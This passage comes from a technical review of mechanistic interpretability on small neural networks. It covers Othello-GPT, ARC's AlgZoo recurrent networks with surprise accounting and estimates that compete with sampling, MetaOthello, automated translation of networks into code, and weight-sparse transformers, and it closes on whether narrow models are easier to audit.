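| Remembering filled squares | Heads that copy the last two moves | A check of the heads that would cover earlier moves |
| Keeping track of colours | An approximate copying account, with 81.8% agreement | The rest of what the heads do |
| Flipping discs | A few neurons, including the one for A4 | A general account that beats the baseline |
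| Correcting wrong guesses | Examples in seven games | The mechanism |
| Recognizing legal moves | Detectors for most patterns | What keeps moves legal when researchers remove the detectors |
| Balancing the probabilities | Neurons in the last layer that suppress legal moves | A test of the proposed reason |

The evidence for every row comes from decoding or intervention. None of these studies proves a bound on how often the network is right, gives a mechanistic estimate of it, or explains the network's remaining errors. Lin and colleagues suggest that illegal moves come from rare positions that the rules handle badly, but did not trace any illegal move to the rules that produced it.

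## Recurrent networks that find the second-largest number

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads its input one item at a time and keeps a short list of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates after every item. The hidden state carries results forward from item to item, whereas Othello-GPT has too few layers to pass a finished board from each move to the next.

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but did not manage to explain it fully.

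All three networks that ARC describes in detail are recurrent. Each reads a list of numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and has to give the position of the second-largest.

| Neurons | Numbers read | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% |

### Reading numbers in turn

The hidden state has one entry per neuron and starts at zero. When the network reads a number x, it computes the new state h′ from the old state h:

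h′ = ReLU(A·h + B·x)

The matrix A mixes the state's old entries, and B gives each neuron its own weight for the new number. The network uses the same A and B at every step. After the last number, a third matrix C turns the state into one logit per position, and the position with the highest logit is the answer. The network has no constant terms, so with d neurons and n input numbers it has d² + d + nd parameters.

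With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC hand-built a 10-parameter network that always finds it. The first neuron adds the new number and the second subtracts it. Each neuron also subtracts its own old value and adds the other neuron's. The first logit is the first neuron minus the second, and the second logit is the reverse. The table shows the network's steps on two inputs.

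| Step | Input (3, 1) | Input (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| State at the start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| State after the first number | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second step, before ReLU | (−3 + 1, 3 − 1) = (−2, 2) | (−1 + 3, 1 − 3) = (2, −2) |
| State after the second number | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Logits | (−2, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Answer | Second position | First position |

For any inputs a and b, the logits are b − a and a − b. When a is negative, ReLU sets the first neuron to zero after the first step, but the second neuron holds −a, which is enough to compute the next step.

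### Six regions in the trained version

The trained network with 10 parameters is nearly as accurate, with about one error in 13,000 inputs. To explain why, ARC first rescaled its neurons, which changes the weights but not the outputs. The input weights are then +1 and −1, as in the hand-built network. The weights in A have the same signs as in the hand-built network but different sizes. Each neuron subtracts at most its own previous value and adds at least the other neuron's previous value.

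Each input is a point (a, b) on a plane. Within a region where the same neurons are active, the network only multiplies and adds, so the difference between its logits is a linear function of a and b. Rays from the origin divide the plane into six such regions, three for positive a and three for negative a.

In four of these regions, only one neuron is active at the end. The signs in C then determine the answer, and the sizes of the weights in A ensure that the whole region lies on the correct side of the line a = b, so the network is always correct there.

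Both neurons are active in the other two regions, which contain the line. The difference between the logits there is u·a − v·b, with u and v positive, so the network is always right in these regions only if u and v are equal. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore switches its answer along a ray that is off the line by about half of 1/2,048 of a radian in each region. The inputs are two independent numbers from a standard bell curve, so all directions are equally likely. The two gaps between the rays and the line together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full turn of 2π, so they contain about 1 in 13,000 inputs, very close to the error rate that ARC measured.

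### Comparing an estimate with sampling

This mechanistic estimate took a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

Estimating a network's accuracy p by running it on N random inputs gives an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take about 2.9 million and typically estimate its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of computation has to be at least as accurate.

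An estimate for a single network could be right by luck. Someone who always guessed 95% would do very well on the 432-parameter network. ARC therefore proposes adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the estimate's squared error over many noisy versions. Training many networks from different random starts would be a better test, but it would take more compute.

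ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the conjecture behind this test, the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, every network has a mechanistic method that does at least as well as sampling with the same computation, given suitable advice about the network's structure. The advice can't be much longer than the list of weights. The method may run the network on some inputs, but it can't extrapolate from those results alone to other inputs. For example, if the network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs, the method can count those hundred, but any prediction of a 1 on another input must be based on the network's structure.

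### Counting surprise in bits

ARC uses a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines it as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, and an event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ has k bits of surprise. The first term is the total surprise of the facts about the network in the explanation that hold for no apparent reason, and the second is the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour given the explanation.

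ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each of these outputs is a coin toss that happened to come up TRUE, which makes 256 bits. Better explanations reduce the total:

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
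|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With the last pattern, one can prove that the two halves always give opposite outputs, so joining them with an OR always gives TRUE. ARC knows there is nothing more to find because it built the circuit by choosing one half at random and making the other its negation.

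For a trained network, ARC compares the total with the amount of optimization used to select its weights, also measured in bits. If the total is no higher than that amount, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC considers the network fully understood.

For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of all the weights and the sizes of the four weights in A, 4 bits for comparing the coefficients of a and b in the four outer regions, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each. The remaining surprise is close to zero, so the total is about 40 bits. The 4 bits look redundant because the signs and sizes already settle those comparisons, but dropping them to get a total of about 36 would not change the conclusion.

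The other side of the comparison, the number of bits of optimization that training applied, is less certain because ARC did not measure it. ARC says only that 40 is plausible, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. The count also depends on which alternatives are considered; for example, an OR gate counts as one bit only if the sole alternative was an AND gate.

### Too many regions to check

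ARC describes its analysis of the 10-parameter network as "pretty 'brute force'", since it checked the regions one at a time. This is practical only for very short lists, because each number the network reads adds a step at which every neuron can be on or off. A network with two neurons that reads two numbers has at most 16 on-off patterns, of which only six matter here. With four neurons and three numbers, the maximum is 4,096, and with 16 neurons and ten numbers, it is 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. Most of these patterns probably never occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

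Checking every region would take far longer than sampling. It would also fail surprise accounting, because each check adds to the total surprise. The optimization that selected a network can't exceed the number of bits needed to store its weights. At 32 bits per weight, the limit for the 432-parameter network is 13,824 bits, so an explanation that used at least one bit per region could cover at most 13,824 regions.

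ARC reduced the number of checks for the 32-parameter network by using approximate symmetries. An exact symmetry in the hand-built network for two numbers shows how this helps. Changing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of the two neurons, which swaps the logits, so checking that the network works for positive a also shows that it works for negative a. In a trained network, the matching weights are only roughly equal, so relying on a symmetry saves computation but introduces some error.

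ARC produced two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and different amounts of computation. They are roughly as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that they amount to a full understanding. The analysis led to a hand-built network for three numbers that is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

### Maximum-tracking neurons

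In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for neurons with a recognizable function. It found five whose weights, after rescaling, are close to +1, −1 or 0 and which receive almost no input from the other eleven neurons.

Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. Let m be the sum of their values before the network reads x. With exact weights, the new values are

neuron 2 = m

neuron 4 = ReLU(x − m)

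Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, m, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number, x, exceeds m, or zero if it doesn't. If x is larger than m, the neurons' sum is m + (x − m) = x, and otherwise it is m. The sum is therefore always the largest number read so far, or zero if all the numbers have been negative.

Three other neurons compare earlier numbers with the latest one. Their new values depend on the old values of neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7, written n₂, n₄, n₆ and n₇:

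neuron 7 = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

neuron 6 = ReLU(n₂ − x)

neuron 1 = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

Neuron 7 gives the overall maximum minus x. Neuron 6 uses only n₂, which does not yet include the number read just before x, so it gives the maximum without that number, minus x. ARC calls a maximum that omits one number a leave-one-out maximum. Neuron 1 compares x with the leave-one-out maximum that omits the number read two steps before x. It computes this maximum as n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇, using values from the previous step. At that step, n₆ was the leave-one-out maximum minus the number read at that step, and n₇ was the overall maximum minus the same number. The overall maximum and the number read at that step cancel, leaving the leave-one-out maximum.

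For the numbers 2, 7, 5 and 4, the exact formulas give:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Adding the latest number, 4, to the last three entries in the bottom row gives 7, 7 and 5. The overall maximum is 7, and it stays 7 if the 5 is left out. Leaving out the 7 lowers it to 5, the second-largest number, which is why leave-one-out maxima are useful. The network still has to find the position of the 5.

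ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

### What the five neurons leave unexplained

The hand-built network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained one can't use a separate neuron for each quantity the hand-built one computes. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones. Most of the eleven neurons outside the group have many strong connections, so, unlike with neurons 2 and 4, a few weights aren't enough to work out what each one does.

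The formulas for the five neurons are also approximate, and ARC did not work out how the errors accumulate. Suppose, for example, that the weights that carry the maximum forward were 0.99 instead of 1, and the first number was the largest. By the time the network read the tenth number, the stored maximum would have shrunk to 91% of its true value, and neuron 4 would treat any number above that level as a new maximum. A further problem is that neuron 1 depends on several approximate values cancelling out.

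ARC concludes that its explanation is incomplete because it doesn't lead to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. It has challenged other researchers to find a method that matches sampling on this network, and says success would be a major research breakthrough.

### Readers who tried the challenge

Martin Keane, one of several readers of the post who began to analyse the network, found that removing almost any neuron sharply reduced its accuracy, so the eleven unexplained neurons do contribute to its performance. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, the network was right every time, which suggests that its errors come from interference by the smaller numbers.

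Keane also proposed an explanation of how the network determines position. In his account, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads, so its angle encodes how long ago a number arrived, and the output matrix converts this angle into a position. A correction about a quarter as large distinguishes whether the largest or the second-largest number came first. Keane and ARC both describe neuron 7 as comparing the latest number with the running maximum.

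He then noticed that the pattern of active neurons is quite stable after a large input. Once that pattern is known, the remaining steps reduce to multiplication by a single matrix, with a different matrix for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. Three directions account for 94 to 98% of the variance in the logits when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87 to 93% when it comes second.

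This is good progress by the standard of decoding or fit, and it addresses a part of the task that the five neurons don't explain. But Keane's formulas cover only lists with two nonzero numbers, on which the network makes no mistakes, so they can't predict how often it fails on ordinary lists of ten. Keane said he was getting close to a mechanistic estimate but did not give one, and he wasn't sure he had followed the brief exactly.

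Another reader fitted the activity of four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest arrived. The fit had an R-squared of 0.992 overall and about 0.95 for some subsets. This reader could only partly explain how the weights produce that behaviour, and had not examined ten of the other neurons.

### Whether this standard is too strict

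An estimate of a network's accuracy is not what most people mean by understanding, because someone could know the accuracy to three decimal places and have no idea how the network works. Most people would say that ARC understands neurons 2 and 4, because it can state what they compute and derive this from their weights.

ARC largely accepts this difference. *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, provided an algorithm can use it to produce estimates. *AlgZoo* describes ARC's approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". Failing ARC's test therefore doesn't rule out people understanding the 432-parameter network in the ordinary sense, and a method that passed might not help them understand it.

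The test reveals a gap that a looser standard would miss. Using the hand-built network's 99% accuracy as an estimate for the trained network gives an error of 3.7 percentage points. Running the trained network on about 33 random lists would typically give an equally good estimate. The leave-one-out account describes a more accurate network than the trained one and doesn't explain why the trained one fails on about one list in 21, which someone would need to understand to know when it fails.

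Nobody needs a mechanistic estimate of average accuracy for a network this small, because running it takes so little compute. ARC is more interested in events too rare to sample. *Competing with sampling* describes an output that is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate that probability from about three million samples, while direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸. Real networks will rarely have such a simple structure, and AlgZoo tests whether anyone can find and use the structure of a trained network.

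The standard is also less strict than a proof, which has to allow for the worst case. In its 2024 post, ARC argues that requiring a proof asks too much of large networks. Mathematicians can't prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but it's a sensible estimate as long as nobody has found a pattern that contradicts it. ARC applied this reasoning to the transformers that find the largest number. It approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and got much closer to the true accuracy than the compact proofs did.

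Matching sampling seems a fair test, since anyone can measure whether a method passes. The criterion for full understanding is harder to apply, because nobody knows exactly how much optimization a network has received. The meaning of "mechanistic" is also unsettled, and an ARC researcher wrote in a 2026 personal overview of its work that the organisation had no clear definition. These problems make the verdict on the 32-parameter network somewhat uncertain. They matter less for the 432-parameter network, because ARC has no estimate for it that competes with sampling.

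### Progress since the challenge

ARC's main advance since January 2026 concerns a different kind of network, wide untrained MLPs. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues that beats sampling on these networks. With about as much computation as N samples require, it sometimes estimated rare-event probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

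ARC compares its work on untrained networks to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. The current method leaves out statistics that training can make important. ARC suggests that extra advice could identify them, but it has not yet worked out how to produce that advice. According to the personal overview, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

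Another difficulty is that the AlgZoo networks in the challenge are recurrent. They apply the same weights at every step, so their steps are not independent of one another. *Competing with sampling* predicts that even untrained recurrent networks will be much harder to estimate than untrained networks with separate weights in each layer.

ARC has also launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, to improve its estimation methods. The contest uses untrained networks without recurrence. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that meets the AlgZoo challenge.

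## Why some small networks yielded and others did not

The six cases differ in size, task, design and standard of explanation, often all at once. The table's third column gives the number of nonlinear steps on the longest path from input to output, counting each softmax and each layer of neurons as one step.

| Task | Parameters | Nonlinear steps | Strictest standard met | Effort, where stated | Remainder |
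|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of four numbers | 8,320 | 1 | Proved bound on accuracy | 102 proof strategies | Small leftover terms; how copying 64 numbers fits into 32 dimensions |
| Modular addition | 226,688 | 2 | Intervention; in a simpler variant, a proved bound on part of one layer | About two years from the first account to that bound | The MLP layer of the original network |
| Composing symmetries | 46,080 | 1 | Proved bound on accuracy for about half the networks | Three teams, 2023 to 2024 | The other half |
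| Checking brackets | Three layers, six heads | 6 | Intervention, in part | Not stated | Over a quarter of the loss |
| Othello | 25.3 million | 16 | Intervention | About 20 hours to find the linear board | How discs flip; how wrong guesses get corrected |
| Second-largest number | 10, 32 and 432 | 2, 3 and 10 | Mechanistic estimate for the two smaller networks | "Substantial effort" on the largest | Most of what 11 of the largest network's 16 neurons do |

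The parameter figure for symmetries counts the three lists of 120 numbers that describe each of the 128 neurons.

The number of nonlinear steps correlates with the outcomes better than the number of parameters does. Researchers proved bounds on accuracy only for networks with one step, and they matched sampling only for networks with two or three. They have done neither for networks with 6, 10 or 16 steps. This pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only six cases, and it isn't clear that anyone has seriously tried to prove a bound for the deeper networks. Deeper networks also tend to be difficult in other ways. Othello-GPT is the deepest of these networks, but it is also the largest and has the most complicated task, so we can't tell from it which of these matters.

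### What parameter count can and cannot explain

The best comparison for parameter count is between a network that finds the largest of four numbers and one that finds the second-largest of ten. The tasks are similar, but the first network has 19 times as many parameters and is much better understood. Different standards of explanation don't fully account for the gap in understanding, because ARC got close to the true accuracy of the largest-number networks by approximating the leftover terms, but has no comparable estimate for the second-largest network, which has 432 parameters.

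So parameter count can't be the main obstacle here. But comparing the two networks doesn't show what is, because the 432-parameter network also reuses its weights at every step, applies ten rounds of ReLU, and takes real numbers as input instead of 64 fixed symbols.

The three networks that find the second-largest number don't separate these causes either, because the networks that read longer lists also had more neurons. A better test would compare two other networks of the same design. One with four neurons that reads ten numbers would have 60 parameters, and one with 16 neurons that reads three numbers would have 320. If depth is the main obstacle, the 60-parameter network should be harder to explain.

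Some of the difference may reflect how much work people have put into each network. ARC argues that researchers pursuing full understanding have put too little effort into slightly complex models and too much into partial accounts of very complex ones. This is plausible, but ARC has itself spent a long time on slightly complex models and still lacks the full understanding it wants.

### Same design, different random start

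The cleanest comparison comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained 100 networks of the same size and depth on the same task, composing symmetries, and applied the same proof to each. The explanation fitted 55 of them and failed on the other 45. The general causes can't explain this split, so the difference must lie in irregularities in the weights that training happened to reach, such as missing neurons.

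This suggests that irregularity itself makes a network harder to explain. One network can be much messier inside than another that is equally small and accurate.

Leftover terms without a pattern also matter, but how much depends on the standard the explanation has to meet. Gross and colleagues tried different ways of bounding these terms in the largest-number networks. One proof, which simplified the path that takes the last number straight to the output, guaranteed an average accuracy of 63.3%. With the same networks and explanation, a cruder bound based only on the leftovers' singular values lowered the guarantee to about 0.0003%, or roughly 57 of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Someone who just wanted to know how the network finds the largest number could have ignored the leftovers.

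### The standard changes the verdict

Simple formulas describe several of the 432-parameter network's neurons well, so the network looks partly explained if the standard is decoding or fit. ARC requires more and therefore reports a failure where another team might have reported a partial success.

Conversely, the account of the board in Othello-GPT meets the intervention standard but not the two stricter ones. The table therefore partly reflects what each team set out to show. Barez and colleagues say the standards of interpretability research are still evolving, and ARC suspects that so few people attempt full understanding partly because of confusion over what counts as an explanation.

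The strictness of the tests can't fully explain why some networks were harder to explain than others. ARC applied the same tests to networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters, and became less confident with each increase in size.

### Othello networks with fewer layers

Lin and colleagues suggested training smaller Othello networks to test the effect of spare capacity. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu had already trained some to answer a different question in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. The networks had one to eight layers, with either one or eight attention heads per layer.

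The smallest network, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time. The others ranged from 98.6% to 99.9%. After the first layer, a linear probe identified the state of the board about equally well in networks of different depths. In the eight-layer network, the probe classified 90.8% of squares correctly after the first layer, or about six wrong squares per board, and its accuracy rose to 99.5% by the sixth layer.

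The researchers then tested whether the networks use this board. They took a position with two possible moves, A and B, and let the network process B. They then changed its activations until the probe read the board that A would have produced, and checked whether the logits resembled those after A. In the eight-layer network, this worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect. A network with four layers and one head gave similar results, but edits to the one-layer network did not work. Hazineh and colleagues concluded that the one-layer network contains a readable board but doesn't use it to choose moves.

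That conclusion may be too strong. If the probe reads the output of the only layer, the only remaining step is the one that turns the vector into logits. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, and a single matrix can't detect those from a list of which disc is where. An edit at that point would probably fail even if the layer had used information about the board earlier in its computation. The last layers of the eight-layer network may be unresponsive to edits for a similar reason.

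The four-layer result is more informative. Halving the depth removes about half the parameters, yet the network still has a board that affects its moves. So the full-sized network probably has more layers than it needs to represent and use the board, but this doesn't establish that the spare capacity makes it harder to explain. Nobody in this study traced how the smaller networks compute the board or the legal moves. Shrinking a network can also introduce errors that need explaining, since the smallest one gets about one move in 20 wrong.

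### Two rule sets in one network

A specialist model might become harder to explain as its task gets broader. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) kept the design of Othello-GPT and varied the breadth of the task, training the network either on one game or on an equal mixture of two.

Besides ordinary Othello, they used three other games:

- In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. If a move encloses four discs in a row, ordinary Othello flips all four, but NoMidFlip leaves the middle two unchanged.
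- DelFlank removes enclosed discs instead of flipping them. It also has a different starting position, and players may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.
- Iago has the same rules as Othello, but the researchers shuffled the tokens, so the token for one square now stands for another.

Each network's score measured how closely its probabilities matched the ideal ones, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for guessing evenly among all moves. For every game, adding a second game lowered the score by at most 0.005.

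| Game tested | Trained on that game alone | Trained on a mixture of two games |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | 0.995 | 0.991 to 0.992 |
| NoMidFlip | 0.988 | 0.983 to 0.984 |
| DelFlank | 0.997 | 0.995 to 0.996 |
| Iago | 0.994 | 0.991 |

The network had room for a second game partly because it stores much of the two games in the same form. Directions from a probe trained on Othello could edit the board in NoMidFlip or DelFlank almost as well as directions from a probe trained on that game itself. For Othello and Iago, the directions initially looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. After a rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment.

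Sharing a board between games creates a problem when the same sequence of moves is legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but leads to different boards. The network then has to divide its probability between the moves that each board allows. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice of game to a short route through the middle of the network. The fourth MLP layer marks the squares where the two boards differ, one attention head in the fifth layer passes this information on, and the fifth MLP layer processes it further.

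To test this, they looked at moves that are legal in exactly one of the two games. On lists that fit both games, Othello's moves received 48% of the probability given to these moves. Steering the route towards Othello raised that share to 68%, and steering it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Steering a different head in the fifth layer had no effect. Removing the route barely changed the network's overall performance, lowering the probability of legal moves from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%.

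The network handled DelFlank differently. Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games to still be legal in Othello at move 10. On longer move sequences that are legal in both games, a probe in the fifth layer read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network had apparently classified the sequences as Othello early on, and the researchers had to intervene in the second or third layer to change that classification.

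These results are fairly encouraging for explaining networks trained on more than one game. The network didn't need a second board to handle a second set of rules, and the part that chooses between similar rules was small enough to find. But Chawla and colleagues explained only what the second game adds. They did not explain how the network computes a board or gets from the board to legal moves, which was already unexplained for one game. The extra mechanism also depends on the pair of games, so each new combination may need its own investigation. All the evidence comes from one network design, mixtures of two games and a single random seed.

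### Several explanations for one network

Even a very small network may not have a single correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this with networks trained on simple Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and check every candidate explanation.

Researchers found many valid explanations using two search methods. Searching first for circuits, they found several that reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the intervention test when the search started with algorithms, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

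In an invented example, a network must determine whether exactly one of two bits, x and y, is 1. Its two neurons compute ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(x + y − 1). The network subtracts twice the second neuron's output from the first's and outputs "yes" if the result is more than one half.

One researcher says the network counts the 1s and subtracts 2 if there are two of them. Another says it checks whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, and answers "yes" if only the first check succeeds. Swapping neuron values between inputs can produce six combinations, and both descriptions predict the network's answer for all six, so no experiment of this kind can show which is right.

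The two descriptions are closely related, so the disagreement is harmless here. Disagreement was less harmless for the networks that compose symmetries, where two teams described quite different algorithms and each supported its account with interventions. An attempt to prove a bound distinguished a better account from both of theirs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* similarly discusses requiring an explanation to satisfy several criteria at once.

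This difficulty doesn't go away when a network gets smaller, but it matters more for some purposes than others. A proof or an estimate needs only one explanation that works, and either description of the two-neuron network gives the right accuracy. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know which procedure a network follows, especially if the candidate procedures give different outputs on untested inputs.

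### Recurrent networks that translate into code

The evidence so far mostly concerns networks that took people months or years to explain. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) fully automated the process for a collection of small recurrent networks. The method produced a Python program with 100% accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks.

The method first searches for the smallest network that can do the task perfectly, then rewrites that network in simpler coordinates. If A is an invertible matrix, one can often replace the hidden state h with A·h and adjust the other weights without changing the outputs, so many networks that look different perform the same computation. The method looks for a version whose weights include many zeros and whole numbers, and rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.

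Next, the method looks for hidden states that form a small number of clusters or lie on a regular grid. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The method could then tabulate how each combination changes when new bits arrive and search for the shortest formula that fits. The resulting program was the usual school method of addition. For example, if both new bits are 1 and there is no carry, it outputs 0 and carries 1.

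The change of coordinates can make the resulting program much simpler. For a network that adds the last five numbers, the program produced without this step had constants such as 198 and 483 and several unexplained subtractions. After the change, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

Grouping the 62 tasks by what they require gives a fairly clear pattern.

| Kind of task | Translated | Not translated |
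|---|---|---|
| Copying, adding or subtracting earlier inputs | 15 | 0 |
| Logic on bits, including parity | 9 | 2 |
| Absolute values and equality | 3 | 1 |
| Simple physics | 3 | 1 |
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | 1 (base 2) | 5 (bases 3 to 7) |
| Running sum modulo a number | 1 (modulo 3) | 5 (modulo 4 to 8) |
| Minimum, maximum or most frequent number | 0 | 5 |
| Other, such as balanced brackets, palindromes and division | 0 | 11 |

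Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. Some networks were close to having a finite set of states, but noise and nonlinearity put a few wrong entries in the table of states. A person could still guess the rule from the table, but the program could not. Other networks stored information as continuous quantities, so they had no finite set of states to find. This happened with the tasks that ask for the most frequent number.

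The method never failed on tasks that only copy or add earlier inputs, which need no nonlinear step. It failed on the running maximum, balanced brackets and addition modulo anything above 3, which are close relatives of three of the six cases. This is more evidence, from a single method applied to many tasks, that nonlinearity makes networks harder to explain. It isn't a controlled comparison, though, because the tasks also needed networks of different sizes, with hidden states of 1 to 81 numbers.

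The success rate is impressive for a process that needs no human insight, and Michaud and colleagues say that many of the failures were narrow. But the conditions were favourable. The researchers discarded every task that no network had learned perfectly, so they had no errors to explain, unlike with the 432-parameter network. They also searched for the smallest network that worked, which limits spare capacity.

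In one case they also formally verified that the program for binary addition is correct for any two binary numbers. The proof doesn't cover the network itself, whose weights the method had rounded while producing the program.

### Transformers trained to have few connections

Researchers can change the training process to produce simpler networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using transformers that predict the next token in Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Their sparsest networks kept only about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron had very few connections.

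The researchers tested the networks on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, freezing each removed part at its average value. A network at that loss typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that were equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

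The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections and is easy to follow. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail on long lists, because longer text lowers the average. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, less than the 0.1 for one bracket among ten. The full network did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary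 networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is stronger evidence for an explanation than most of the bracket studies could offer.

There are also reasons for caution. Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the explanation covers only the nine that matter for this task. The simple picture of the bracket circuit omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. The researchers also say that freezing parts at their averages isn't a perfect test, and that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing.

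These networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary ones of similar ability. With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. The researchers have not yet gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the networks easy to interpret.

They also found that making a network wider, while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, improved its predictions and its interpretability. This suggests that extra capacity doesn't always make a network harder to explain. More neurons may help if each has only a few connections, because the network doesn't have to use the same neuron for several jobs. In the 432-parameter network, the five neurons that ARC could explain were the ones with few strong connections. The density of a network's connections therefore seems to predict how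 hard it is to explain better than its size does.

A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these networks can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary networks. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which makes the overall share less informative. In a network with one nonzero weight in a thousand, 99.9% of the weights would count as interpretable even if nobody understood the nonzero ones. The share among the nonzero weights is more informative, but it doesn't show how they work together, since one weight can contribute differently to many circuits.

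## What the cases imply for auditing specialist models

Several writers recommend narrow AI systems over general ones. Some argue that a narrow system can do less harm, and others that it is easier to control or test. Few argue that a narrow system's internals are easier to understand, which is the claim the six cases test most directly.

### Who makes the claim, and on what grounds

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) comes closest to making that argument. It suggests that narrow systems may "be easier to understand mechanistically" and that their properties may be easier to verify, but it gives this as one motive for building such systems and doesn't test it. *Smaller safer AI models may be key to unlocking business value*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, makes a stronger claim, that small task-specific models "can be more easily audited". Its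 reasons are limited access rights, less exposure of data and more predictable behaviour, none of which concerns a model's internals.

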